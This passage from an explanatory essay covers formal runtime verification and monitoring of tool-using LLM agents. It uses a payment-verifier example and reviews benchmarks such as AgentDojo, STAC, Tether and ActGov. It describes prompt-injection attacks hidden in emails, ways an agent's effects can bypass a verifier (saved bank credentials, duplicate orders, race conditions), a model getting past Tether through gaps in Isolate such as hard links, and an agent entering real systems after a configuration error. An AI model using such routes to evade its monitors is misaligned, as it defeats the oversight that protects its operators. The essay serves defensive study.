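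Schneider uses an argument of this form to show that the absence of information flow is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. A system has a property if each of its runs does, so it still has the property after losing some of them. But the agent that tosses a coin can start to leak information if it loses two of its four possible runs. Although refusing a step never breaks a safety property, a verifier could cause this leak by refusing morning payments when the balance is low and afternoon payments when it is high.

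Michael Clarkson and Schneider later introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a requirement on the whole set of runs a system could produce. Secrecy is the usual example. Ligatti and colleagues mention another, that the cryptographic keys a program generates must be uniformly distributed across its runs, which nobody can judge from a single key.

Monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter safety property, as Schneider notes. One example is the rule that an agent may not send messages after reading a file. If two runs differ only in the file's contents, and the agent makes the same random draws in both, the runs are identical until the agent reads the file. After that it sends nothing in either run, so outsiders see the same thing whatever the file contains. This argument requires that "message" cover everything an outsider can observe, including payments, and that the secret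 reach the agent only through the file.

*Label tracking* is a less drastic substitute. The verifier labels each piece of data as secret or public, treats anything computed from a secret as secret, and refuses to send secret data to outsiders. The agent can still send public data. But once a language model has read a secret, nobody can tell which words of its output depend on it, so the verifier has to label all of that output secret, even a thank-you note to Harlow. The decision to act needs a label too, because a payment of the correct amount can still reveal the balance by its timing. A verifier can check this rule on a single run, but enforcing it means refusing many harmless steps.

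### A replay of recorded attacks

Rules about the past are useful only if the verifier has a record of the events they mention. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested such rules on recordings included in existing benchmarks. In AgentDojo, one of these benchmarks, attackers hide instructions in emails and other material that an agent reads during ordinary tasks. In STAC, another benchmark, each attack is a chain of calls that look harmless individually but lead to a harmful final call.

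Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules in a temporal logic that can refer to data and to elapsed time. One of them covers destructive actions such as deleting or cancelling:

for every *a*, if destructive(*a*) happens, then approved(*a*) happened earlier

The other four have the same form and cover disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing devices or settings. Kekatos and colleagues ran the recordings through MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against such formulas. GPT-4o produced the AgentDojo runs in the table.

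| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |

We can learn little about temporal logic from these figures, because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. The user sends only one message, at the start of each run, so no one can approve an action proposed later. This makes approved(*a*) always false, so the rule above forbids every destructive action. The other rules also reduce to bans on actions, and a list of suspicious words in tool names would have flagged the same runs. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs, because both the legitimate tasks and the attacks involve paying people.

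The recordings from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to ask before it changes anything, do contain approvals. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs, but τ-bench has no attacks to detect. The attack recordings also lack clock times, so Kekatos and colleagues could test rules such as "consent expires after 24 hours" only on logs they wrote for the purpose. Those tests show that the monitor handles time correctly, but they don't show whether such rules catch attacks.

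Checking a run's history helped when the recordings contained it. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs that make the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The harmless run sends money to a supplier from the past transactions, while the attack sends it to an account that appears only in an email. A rule that flags transfers only to payees absent from earlier account data separates the two. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule cut the number of harmless banking runs flagged from 11 of 25 to 6 of 25, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. With so few harmless runs, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the rule works only if an attacker cannot plant false entries in the record.

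Kekatos and colleagues also ran the STAC logs through VeriMon, a version of MonPoly's core that researchers have proved correct with a proof assistant. It flagged the same 347 chains, as did DejaVu, an independently developed monitor. This agreement is to be expected, because VeriMon's proof, like LEANGUARD's proofs, covers only how the program applies its rules, and the unverified monitors were already applying them correctly. A proof about the monitor cannot add missing approvals to a log or make the five rules cover the calendar changes that completed some of the attacks.

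A verified monitor also cannot correct an error in how the log was made. The program that turned tool names into events initially treated "ack" in a name as a sign of acknowledgement, even in `invite_user_to_slack`. It recorded 595 calls to this tool and a similar one as approvals, which stopped the rules from flagging violations for the rest of those runs. Kekatos and colleagues corrected the mistake, but a verified monitor reading the original log would have reached the same wrong verdicts.

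The study replayed old runs without blocking anything. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call, so a live verifier could have intervened. The replays do not show what the agent would have done after a refusal. Kekatos and colleagues consider the five general rules suitable for choosing runs for people to review, but too imprecise to block actions automatically.

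### Requirements about meaning

The rules did worse on R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe. They flagged 71 of the 301 unsafe records and 44 of the 270 safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve misinformation, bad advice or privacy breaches, where the harm is in the text and the sequence of actions looks ordinary.

Suppose the agent emails Harlow that its $600 went out this morning, although the verifier had refused the payment. "The agent never sends a false statement" is a safety property, since the bad event happens at a definite step, and the verifier could refuse the email before it leaves. Schneider's theorem therefore does not rule out enforcing it. But Ligatti and colleagues' condition also requires that a program be able to compute whether a run is acceptable, and nobody knows how to write a program that decides whether an arbitrary email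 is true. A verifier can check that the recipient is an approved supplier and that the text contains no account numbers, but a false email can pass both checks.

The company can make part of the requirement enforceable by no longer letting the agent write free text. The agent would choose an invoice, and the verifier would insert its number and its status from the ledger into a fixed sentence. A false statement about a payment could then come only from an error in the ledger or the template. But the agent could no longer explain to Harlow why the money is late.

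## Whether the verifier sees every effect

The proof for the daily cap is about *T*, a number in the verifier's memory that changes only when the verifier accepts a payment or resets the total at midnight. Suppose the agent also has a web browser for tracking deliveries, and somebody saved the company's online banking password in it. If the agent pays Harlow's $600 on the bank's website, the verifier receives no proposal and *T* does not change. The proof is still valid, but the cap no longer limits what the company can lose. Comparing *T* with the ledger would not reveal the problem, because the ledger lists only the payments the verifier accepted.

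### The effect boundary

The *effect boundary* is the interface through which all of the agent's actions on the outside world are supposed to pass. In the invoice example, it is the `pay` interface, with the verifier in front of it. *Complete mediation* means that none of these actions bypass the interface. Anderson's panel similarly required a reference monitor to check every reference.

Moon and Varshney's theorem about agentic frameworks needs a slightly stronger condition, which they call *effect exclusivity*. Every outside effect available to the agent must go through the framework's typed actions, and the formal model must contain an event for it. Suppose the bank adds a $25 fee to urgent transfers. The agent proposes an urgent payment of $1,400, the verifier checks it, and the formal model records "paid 1,400", but $1,425 leaves the account. The payment went through the verifier, but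 the formal model has no event for the fee.

A corollary extends the theorem to the running system. If every outside effect corresponds to an event in the model, then every outside effect obeys the policy. Dafny checks the theorem but cannot check this condition. Somebody has to establish it by examining the machine the agent runs on, including its files, network connections and any code that can act without going through the framework.

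The company can give the bank credentials only to the verifier and have the bank reject any order that arrives without them. The browser can then open the bank's website but cannot log in. This is more reliable than searching for every route to the bank, because a single missed route would let orders bypass the verifier. A firewall that lets the agent's machine connect only to a short list of addresses removes many other routes. These measures all depend on settings that people can get wrong. Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* describes a 2026 security evaluation in which a configuration error gave an agent internet access and it entered three real systems.

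An effect can also pass through the boundary without leaving a trace in the state. Moon and Varshney found a case of this in their second test program, which looks up documents. A language model wrote the program's specification from a template whose fields did not match what the program does, and in one version the model left the relevant field empty. The safety rule applied to every entry in that field, so with no entries it could not fail, just as "every payment in the ledger went to an approved supplier" is true of a ledger in which nobody records anything. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three automatic checks that Moon and Varshney had built to catch weak specifications.

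### The trusted base

Effect exclusivity is one part of the trusted base on which any such proof depends. For a verifier like the company's, the trusted base usually also includes:

- The parser, which turns the model's text into a typed proposal. The verifier and the bank have to read an amount in the same way. An American program reads "1.400" as one dollar and forty cents, while a German one reads it as fourteen hundred.
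- The compiler, which translates the verifier's source code into the instructions that the machine runs. The proof is about the source code.
- The operating system, which stops the agent's programs from changing the verifier's memory and files. Without this protection, the agent could set *T* back to 0 after each payment.
- The network rules and credentials that close other routes to the bank.
- The proof checker, which must reject invalid proofs, and the hardware.

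The trusted base is large even if the verifier's own code is short, because it includes the operating system. Linux is many times larger than the operating system that Anderson's panel considered too large to examine. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend also running the agent in a *sandbox*, which restricts what its process can reach, to limit the damage from a bug in the framework. But many sandboxes rely on the same kernel.

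According to Moon and Varshney, a deployed system can go wrong because the proof fails, because some effect bypasses the model, or because the policy leaves out something its authors wanted. Dafny detects only a failed proof.

### Between the check and the payment

Even when every payment goes through the verifier, the bank's actions can differ from what the verifier checked. Suppose *T* is $3,200 and the verifier accepts a $1,400 payment to Northgate. The program that sends orders to the bank gets no reply within 30 seconds, so it sends the order again. The bank carries out both orders. Northgate has received $2,800 and a total of $6,000 has left the account today, but the verifier has recorded one payment and a total of $4,600.

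LEANGUARD's reservations stop an agent from repeating a payment while its outcome is unknown, but they do not help here because the agent made only one proposal. The usual remedy is to give each order a unique number and have the bank carry out at most one order per number. The cap then depends on the bank handling these numbers correctly, so the trusted base must include that part of the bank's software.

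Two payments that arrive together can cause a similar problem. Suppose two agents share the account, *T* is $3,200, and one agent proposes a payment of $1,400 while the other proposes $1,200. If the verifier handles the proposals in parallel, both checks may read $3,200 before either payment changes it. They compute totals of $4,600 and $4,400, both under the cap, so both payments go out and the total reaches $5,800. The induction for the cap does not cover this case because it assumes that each step finishes before the next one starts. To ensure this, the verifier has to read the total, check the payment and update the total as one indivisible operation.

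### Where the bugs in verified software were

Bugs found in formally verified software suggest which parts of the trusted base fail in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it.

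| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece |
| Specification | 2 | A test compared the wrong variable and could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The protocols, which tell the servers how to agree, are notoriously hard to implement, and mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on a search that specifically included protocol bugs, but they found none. The proofs had worked well for the parts they covered. Most of the bugs the search did find were in a few hundred lines of connecting code, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in the operating system or the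 hardware, so their count does not show that those parts are safe.

Two of the bugs resemble the bank's repeated payment. When the network delivered an update twice, Chapar's servers applied it twice, so an old value could overwrite a newer one. IronFleet's servers handled repeated requests correctly, but its specification did not require them to. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled this handling by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that, as they understood it, the property they had proved did not include handling each request exactly once. A company using IronFleet for payments would need to know about this omission.

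Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. One of these crashes happened in a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory, which the proof did not cover. A crash like this in the invoice verifier would stop all payments, but it would not break the cap.

Compilers show a similar pattern. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Each program had only one correct output, so any difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

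One of these compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in the unverified part that first processes the source program. It also exposed a mistake in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. A later tool in the chain caught the oversized numbers. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's optimizing stages, but it found 49 in the same stages of the compiler GCC and 75 in those of LLVM. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the early stage. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert and could not make the version then under development produce wrong code.

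This evidence is old and covers only a few systems. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports that people still disagree considerably about whether machine-checked proofs are practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. In 2026, Antithesis, which sells software testing, described bugs in implementations of Raft, the protocol Verdi also uses. Raft has a formal specification, but these implementations had not been proved correct. Antithesis concluded that the code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest the same.

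### How much one action can do

PocketFlow has only four types of action, and the verifier can determine from an action's type and arguments which event it should cause. The same is true of `pay`. But the effect of a general shell command such as `python month_end.py` also depends on what the script contains, which files are on the disk and what other machines reply. A verifier that receives only the command's text must either refuse it or accept it without being able to predict its effects. Running the command to find out doesn't help if that changes files or sends data before the verifier has decided.

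*Tether*, a system from Google DeepMind and its academic partners, runs the command without letting it change the real files. One step works as follows:

1. Tether places a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the existing files, but everything it writes goes into the layer.
2. While the command runs, a component called Isolate records its *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, for example, or contacts another machine. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
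3. Isolate translates this record into 11 types of abstract action, including "read", "copy" and "upload".
4. A monitor written in Lean 4 checks the abstract actions against the policy. If it allows all of them, Tether applies the changes in the layer to the real files. Otherwise it discards the layer.

Network requests cannot wait until the end, because a program often needs the reply before it can continue. The proxy therefore submits each request for a decision when it arrives, and the decision is based on the actions recorded so far. Tether can discard a file afterwards, but it cannot recall a request once it is sent.

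Suppose an agent may upload status reports to an outside site but must not send it the contents of `data/servers.csv`. It proposes three commands:

| Command | Abstract action | Report's label at the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `scratch/report.txt` | upload | Public | Allow |
| Copy `data/servers.csv` over the report | copy | Public, then Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload `scratch/report.txt` | upload | Sensitive | Refuse |

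The first and third commands are identical, character for character. The verdict changes because Tether keeps a label for every file, with four levels of confidentiality: Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. It also keeps a label for the agent itself, which covers everything the language model has read. Write *L*(*f*) for the label of file *f*, *A* for the agent's label, and max for the stricter of two labels. Leaving aside labels on folders, the main rules are:

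- When the agent reads *f*, *A* becomes max(*A*, *L*(*f*)).
- When the agent copies *f* over *g*, *L*(*g*) becomes *L*(*f*).
- When the agent writes its own text to *g*, *L*(*g*) becomes max(*L*(*g*), *A*).
- The agent may upload *f* to an outside site only if max(*A*, *L*(*f*)) is Public.

Copying a file does not change *A*, because the contents never reach the language model. An agent that has copied the sensitive file can therefore still upload a different, public one. If a command prints the file to the screen, the contents do reach the model, *A* rises to Sensitive, and the agent can no longer upload anything to that site.

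The labels also keep the policy short. Dogwood, a rule engine from AWS, checks rules against a log of past tool calls and keeps no labels, so each of its rules can follow a file through only a fixed number of copies. If *m* kinds of action can copy a file, covering every chain of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns. With five kinds of action and up to three copies, that is 155 patterns, and they still miss a chain of four. A broader rule could block uploads of any file written after someone read `data/servers.csv`, which would cover chains of any length but also block a new copy of a public template. Tether's single upload rule handles all of these cases correctly.

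System calls do not fully show where data came from. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Isolate cannot determine whether the second file contains anything from the first, so it treats the second file as if it does. This is an *over-approximation*, a model that includes every effect that could have occurred and possibly some that did not. Under these rules, an assumed transfer can only make a label stricter than necessary, which can cause a false refusal but will not let sensitive data out.

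### Seven invariants and an unproved translation

The policy that Tether's developers used in their tests has 24 rules, too many for anyone to be sure how they interact. The developers therefore stated seven invariants and proved them in Lean, with a language model writing the proofs and Lean checking them:

- Secret data never enters the agent's context, provided that there is none in it at the start.
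- Once the agent has observed sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it cannot gain higher privileges.
- The agent cannot create, change or delete protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- Once the agent has observed sensitive, secret or untrusted data, most of those exceptions no longer apply, and the only protected files it can change are caches.
- Secret data stays on the local network, and sensitive data goes no further than the application's own services.
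- No data reaches a host on the blocklist.
- If the task comes with a list of permitted hosts, the agent can contact only those, the local network and the application's own services.

The proofs are by induction and cover allowed sequences of any length, from any initial state. But they are about abstract actions, and no proof covers Isolate's translation into those actions. If Isolate fails to report a copy, the label on the new file is too low, and the monitor may allow an upload that it should refuse, even though all seven theorems remain true. The translation is therefore part of the trusted base, together with the Linux kernel, the file layer, the network proxy and Lean.

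The developers tested the translation instead. They generated random sequences of file operations whose correct abstract actions they knew, carried out each sequence with randomly chosen shell commands, and compared the resulting labels and verdicts. They also had a language model try to get past Tether on ten tasks. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third. The successful attempts were due to gaps in Isolate, such as its handling of hard links, which give one file two names. As in Fonseca and colleagues' study, the bugs were in the code that connects the proved part to the operating system. The 0% result comes from one attacking model in a small artificial environment, so other gaps may remain.

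### Results on recorded runs

Tether's developers replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has system administration tasks, and LinuxArena has software engineering tasks in simulated production environments. Each includes harmless runs and runs in which the agent also pursued a harmful goal. The developers compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model to judge commands. They ran Auto Mode once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added as text.

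| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs refused, MonitoringBenchHonest | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | Harmless runs refused, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 |

Tether blocked every attack in this set and refused 2.3% of the harmless runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0% on LinuxArena. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy refused only 1.7% of the harmless runs but missed two attacks, so the choice there depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false refusal. Auto Mode could also give different verdicts on the same run when the developers repeated the test.

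Of Tether's 74 false refusals, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files, and seven involved contact with undeclared hosts. The developers think Tether was right to stop these runs, although it might do better to ask the user. The other 17 came from over-approximation. A command that searches every file for a word opens the secret files too, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

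Tether's perfect score on attacks is less informative than it looks, because the developers' definition of scope nearly guaranteed it. They counted a run as in scope only if Tether could trace and model every action in it, and they excluded attacks that violated no rule about the flow of data or access to the system. They also refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks, so the false-refusal rates may be higher on unfamiliar work. Even at the measured overall rate of 4.7%, if one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would stop about 47 harmless runs for every attack.

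Much of what agents did in these benchmarks was out of scope. Isolate stops tracing when the main command ends, so it cannot follow programs that continue in the background. It also cannot follow data through a database. Tether can detect and block both kinds of activity. The developers report that blocking both would intercept another 36.3% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5% of the LinuxArena runs. They give no false-refusal rate for this stricter policy, which would stop any honest task that needs a database.

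According to the developers, a further 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require a judgment about content. If an agent makes a harmful change to a source file its task allows it to edit, Isolate can record the write correctly and every rule will still permit it. Tether could prevent the change only by refusing edits to that file, including the one the user asked for.

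## Turning intentions into rules a verifier can check

A verifier can enforce only the rules somebody wrote for it, even if it observes every effect. The company wrote its three payment rules so that its money would go to real suppliers for things it ordered and received. The verifier has the rules but no record of that purpose, and a dishonest supplier can satisfy all three rules.

### An invoice for goods that never arrived

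Suppose Northgate Paper, an approved supplier, sends invoice 1043 for 40 boxes of paper, totaling $1,150, but never ships them. A clerk enters the invoice in the books, and the agent proposes `pay(Northgate Paper, $1,150, 1043)`. The verifier accepts the payment because Northgate is on the supplier list, the invoice is unpaid and comes from Northgate for exactly $1,150, and the company has paid out only $2,000 so far today.

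Nothing malfunctioned here. The agent may be perfectly honest, the payment went through the verifier, and the proof for the daily cap still holds. Soundness is the claim

*accepted* ⊆ *permitted*

which means that every transition the verifier accepts is one that the rules permit. The company wants *accepted* ⊆ *wanted*, where *wanted* contains the transitions it would approve if it knew all the facts. That would follow from soundness if *permitted* ⊆ *wanted* were also true, but the payment for invoice 1043 is permitted and unwanted. No proof can establish this second inclusion for everything the company cares about, because the proof would need a definition of *wanted* and nobody has written one. If somebody did, the definition would be another set of rules, and the company could ask the same question about those.

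The obvious repair is a rule about deliveries. Accountants already compare each invoice with the order and with the warehouse's record of what arrived. But a first attempt, such as "the warehouse has recorded a delivery from this supplier", would still let invoice 1043 through, because Northgate delivered some paper last month. Tying the delivery to the order is better, although Northgate could then deliver 40 boxes once and bill for them twice, as invoices 1043 and 1051. The rule against paying an invoice twice doesn't help, since the numbers differ. The company needs a rule that uses up the deliveries:

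for every order *o*, boxes paid for on *o* ≤ boxes received on *o*

This rule stops both tricks, but it also stops every payment to Harlow Freight, because haulage is a service and doesn't arrive in boxes. An exception for services would let Harlow's bills through, but it would also give a dishonest supplier a reason to bill for "consulting". The rule also only counts boxes, so 40 boxes of damp paper would pass.

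Each improvement adds a field to the verifier's state, and somebody has to fill it in correctly. If the agent could record deliveries itself, a fraudster's email might cause it to record one that never happened.

### How a specification can fail

Invoice 1043 passed verification because the policy had no rule about deliveries. The other rows of this table show that a policy can also fail when it has a rule on the subject.

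| Fault | What the company wants | What the verifier checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | To pay only for goods that arrived | Nothing about deliveries | It pays invoice 1043 |
| Mistranslated rule | Two managers approve any payment over $2,000 | The payment has at least two approvals | One manager approves twice |
| Vacuous rule | A manager approves every payment abroad | Every payment marked "foreign" has an approval | Nobody fills in the mark, so the rule never applies |
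| Conflicting rules | Freight payments that both Harlow and the accountant can trace | The memo includes the shipment number, and the memo contains only the invoice number | It refuses every freight payment |

The company will probably notice the conflict within days, when Harlow phones to ask about its money. The *vacuous* rule, which is true whatever happens, can go unnoticed for years because its log shows no violations, just like the log of a rule that everybody obeys. The test that could never fail in Fonseca and colleagues' study shows that expert programmers make this mistake too.

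Conflicting rules can cause more harm in a proof than when the verifier is running. Suppose a tool tries to prove that the rules imply some invariant by searching for a payment that satisfies every rule but breaks the invariant. No freight payment satisfies both memo rules, so the search will never find a freight payment, whatever the invariant is. If the rules conflicted for every payment, the tool would report a proof of any invariant, including that the company never pays more than a dollar. The tool therefore has to check first that at least one payment of each kind can satisfy all the rules.

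### Translation from ordinary language

Most companies keep their rules in manuals, contracts and employees' memories. Someone has to turn these rules into formulas, and developers increasingly have a language model write the first draft. Dantas and colleagues call this step the bottleneck in making agents safe. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

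Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark, gives a model a description of a task in English and asks for the same task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which states what objects exist, what is true at the start and what should be true at the end. An ordinary planning program can then search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time but correct PDDL only 24.8% of the time, so about seven in ten of its answers were well formed but wrong. If the English asks for the red block on top of the blue one and the model writes the goal the other way round, the planner will find a plan that provably reaches the stated goal but leaves the blocks in the wrong order.

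GPT-4o is an old model, so we can't infer from these scores how often a current one would get the same tasks wrong. Describing a planning puzzle also differs from formalizing a payment policy. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their survey's nine principal claims the lowest grade of certainty, because each depends on one or two studies in narrow domains.

The gap between valid and correct formulas will probably still matter as models improve, because software can automatically check only whether a formula is valid. A parser rejects a formula with a missing bracket, but a program could reject a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning only if it had some independent account of what the English meant.

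Evidence from 2026 is less direct. The two machine-drafted LEANGUARD rules that were stricter than the written policy caused refusals, which someone can investigate. A rule that is too lax causes no refusals, so a team that looks for translation errors by reading refusals will mainly find rules that are too strict.

### A specification written without sight of the code

Moon and Varshney tested a different risk in machine-written specifications. A model that reads a program before specifying it may describe what the program does instead of what it should do. If the payment software doesn't check the supplier list, a specification copied from the software would allow payments to anyone, and the software would pass verification.

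They therefore divided the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code of a small agent program, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the formal parts. The step that wrote the safety property received only an *interface contract*, which lists the types of data and actions that the parts of the program exchange, and a template for the property. It did not receive the code. A later step used the code to build a formal model of the program but could not change the property.

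Moon and Varshney describe this barrier with a formula:

MI(*P*; *I* | *R*, *θ*) = 0

MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. *P* is the property, *I* the implementation, *R* the contract and template together, and *θ* the weights of the language model. The formula means that once *R* and *θ* are fixed, the property reveals nothing more about the code. This is true by construction, and the barrier stops the model from looking at the code while it writes. But information about the code can still reach the model in two ways. An earlier step explored the code before writing the contract, so *R* can carry information about the implementation. PocketFlow, the framework in the experiment, has also been public since 2024, so the model may have seen its code in training.

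Each specification then had to pass three gates before the final attempt at a proof:

1. *Resolution.* The specification must parse and pass Dafny's type checks within 30 seconds.
2. *Vacuity.* The pipeline hollows out the proof. It reduces the inductive invariant to a statement that the data are well formed and deletes the contents of the lemmas. Dafny must reject the result. If Dafny accepts it, the specification demanded so little that it needed no real proof.
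3. *Discrimination.* A language model plants a plausible mistake in the proof file, and Dafny must reject that as well.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two programs, with and without the barrier. For the program that reads files, the barrier made little difference. The model that could see the code added a clause about the consistency of the history, a more specific starting point and comments citing lines of the source. It did not make the error the barrier was built to prevent, which is copying the program's behavior into the property.

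The document-lookup program caused the trouble because the template had no field for what it does. The model behind the barrier used an existing field as a stand-in, which gave the safety rule something to check. The model with access to the code recognized that the field didn't fit and left it empty, so the rule had nothing to check and could not fail. In this case, the model with more information wrote the worse specification, which still passed all three gates.

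The gates did not detect the empty safety rule because they hollowed out or damaged only the part of the proof that shows the program keeps its invariant. The rule was in another part, among the consequences that Dafny derives from the invariant. Dafny rejected the damaged versions, as the gates required, but for reasons unrelated to the safety rule.

Moon and Varshney also propose checking that every safety rule has something to apply to in at least one state the program can reach. This check would have caught the empty field, but it would miss a model of the program that records one document lookup in a hundred, because the field would no longer be empty. The stand-in has a different weakness, since a limit designed for one kind of data may be wrong for another. The experiment had only four runs on two small programs, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

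### Testing the rules themselves

The company could use similar methods to find vacuous rules in its payment policy. For each rule, it could check whether any payment in the past year would have broken it and, if none would have, whether a solver can construct one that would, using only values that occur in the books. The rule about foreign payments fails this test because the "foreign" mark is always blank. If a programmer lets the solver fill in the mark, the solver will construct a marked payment that no clerk would ever enter, and the programmer will miss the problem.

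Having a language model plant a mistake in a gate is an example of *mutation testing*, which means introducing a deliberate fault to see whether anything detects it. The company might change its cap from $5,000 to $50,000, or delete the rule about approved suppliers, and rerun its test payments. If every verdict stays the same, the tests would also fail to detect that mistake if someone made it by accident. But a tester can only alter rules that exist, so no mutation of the company's three rules would have revealed that they didn't cover deliveries.

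To find missing rules, people need to state what they want in a second way and compare the two statements. Tether's developers did this when they proved seven invariants about a policy of 24 rules. *ActGov* makes such a comparison part of writing the policy. A language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools. Records of harmless tasks then reveal rules that are too strict, and records of successful attacks reveal conditions that are missing. After each revision, a solver called Z3 looks for a case that satisfies this formula:

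there exist *r* and *v* such that Domain(*r*) and Policy(*r*, *v*) and not *A*(*r*, *v*)

Here *r* is a record that describes a proposed call and its context, Domain(*r*) means that *r* is a legal record, and Policy(*r*, *v*) means that the policy gives *r* the verdict *v*. *A* is a safety assertion written beforehand, for example that the verdict is "deny" whenever the payee's account number came from an untrusted email. If Z3 finds a suitable *r* and *v*, they form a counterexample, and the policy goes back for revision. If it proves that no assertion has a counterexample, administrators review the rules and ActGov freezes them for use.

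This result guarantees only that no record the system can represent leads to a verdict that breaks one of the assertions. ActGov's claim that it "guarantees the absence of conflicting rules or exploitable loopholes" is too strong. The company's original state has no field for deliveries, so Z3 could not construct a payment for missing goods, and nobody could write an assertion that forbids one. If somebody added that field and asserted that the verifier allows a payment only when the goods have arrived, Z3 would find a case like invoice 1043 almost at once, but that person would already have thought of the problem.

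The invariants also have to be written independently of the rules. If one model derives both from the same ambiguous paragraph, it may misread the paragraph the same way twice, and the proof will succeed even though the rules are wrong. A manager and a language model are unlikely to make the same mistake, so the manager can write the invariants while the model drafts the rules.

Counterexamples help people as well as programs. The manager who approves the policy may not be able to read a formula, but she can read "these rules would allow a $1,150 payment to Northgate with no delivery recorded" and object. But a solver usually finds one counterexample at a time, and there may be millions. The manager will learn most from cases that differ in ways that matter to her, and the solver has no information about which differences matter.

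Replaying past calls needs no solver. Replaying last year's payments under the rule about boxes would have shown that Harlow would never be paid. Replay is worse at catching rules that are too lax, because the record shows which payments went out but usually not which were mistakes. If Northgate sent two false invoices last year and nobody noticed, a policy that permits both will still match the record.

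### Greenlight and the claim of certainty

Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview in December 2026, combines most of these methods in a commercial product. In UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents*, which relays a report by Fortune, Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, claims that it covers every combination of an agent's actions "within a specified model". This limits the proof to what the customer has specified and modelled. Bice also told his audience, according to Computertrends, that Greenlight is one tool among several. AWS states a similar condition in a post about an older service, which checks language models' answers against a company's rules, promising "absolute certainty under given assumptions". Garman made a broader claim in his keynote, as ITWeb reported it, saying that automated reasoning works with absolute certainty and that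 the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation".

Garman is right about rules that are already formulas, because a formula has one meaning and a solver applies it exactly as written. But customers write their rules in ordinary language, and the language model that turns them into a draft policy can misinterpret them before any proof begins.

The documentation for AWS's older service treats this as an everyday problem. AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" and offers help in detecting ambiguous text. A valid proof has no error rate, so the missing percent must come from a step that is not a proof, most likely the translation between language and logic. "Up to" marks the best case, so the accuracy a typical customer gets is unclear. AWS's *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy* explains how to change a policy by talking to an assistant when its tests fail or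 its wording is ambiguous. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announces that reviewers can compare each generated rule with the passage it came from. This is a good way to catch the rule about two managers, because the reviewer sees "two managers" next to a formula that counts approvals. A reviewer who works from the rules back to the text can still overlook a sentence that produced no rule, so somebody should also read the whole document.

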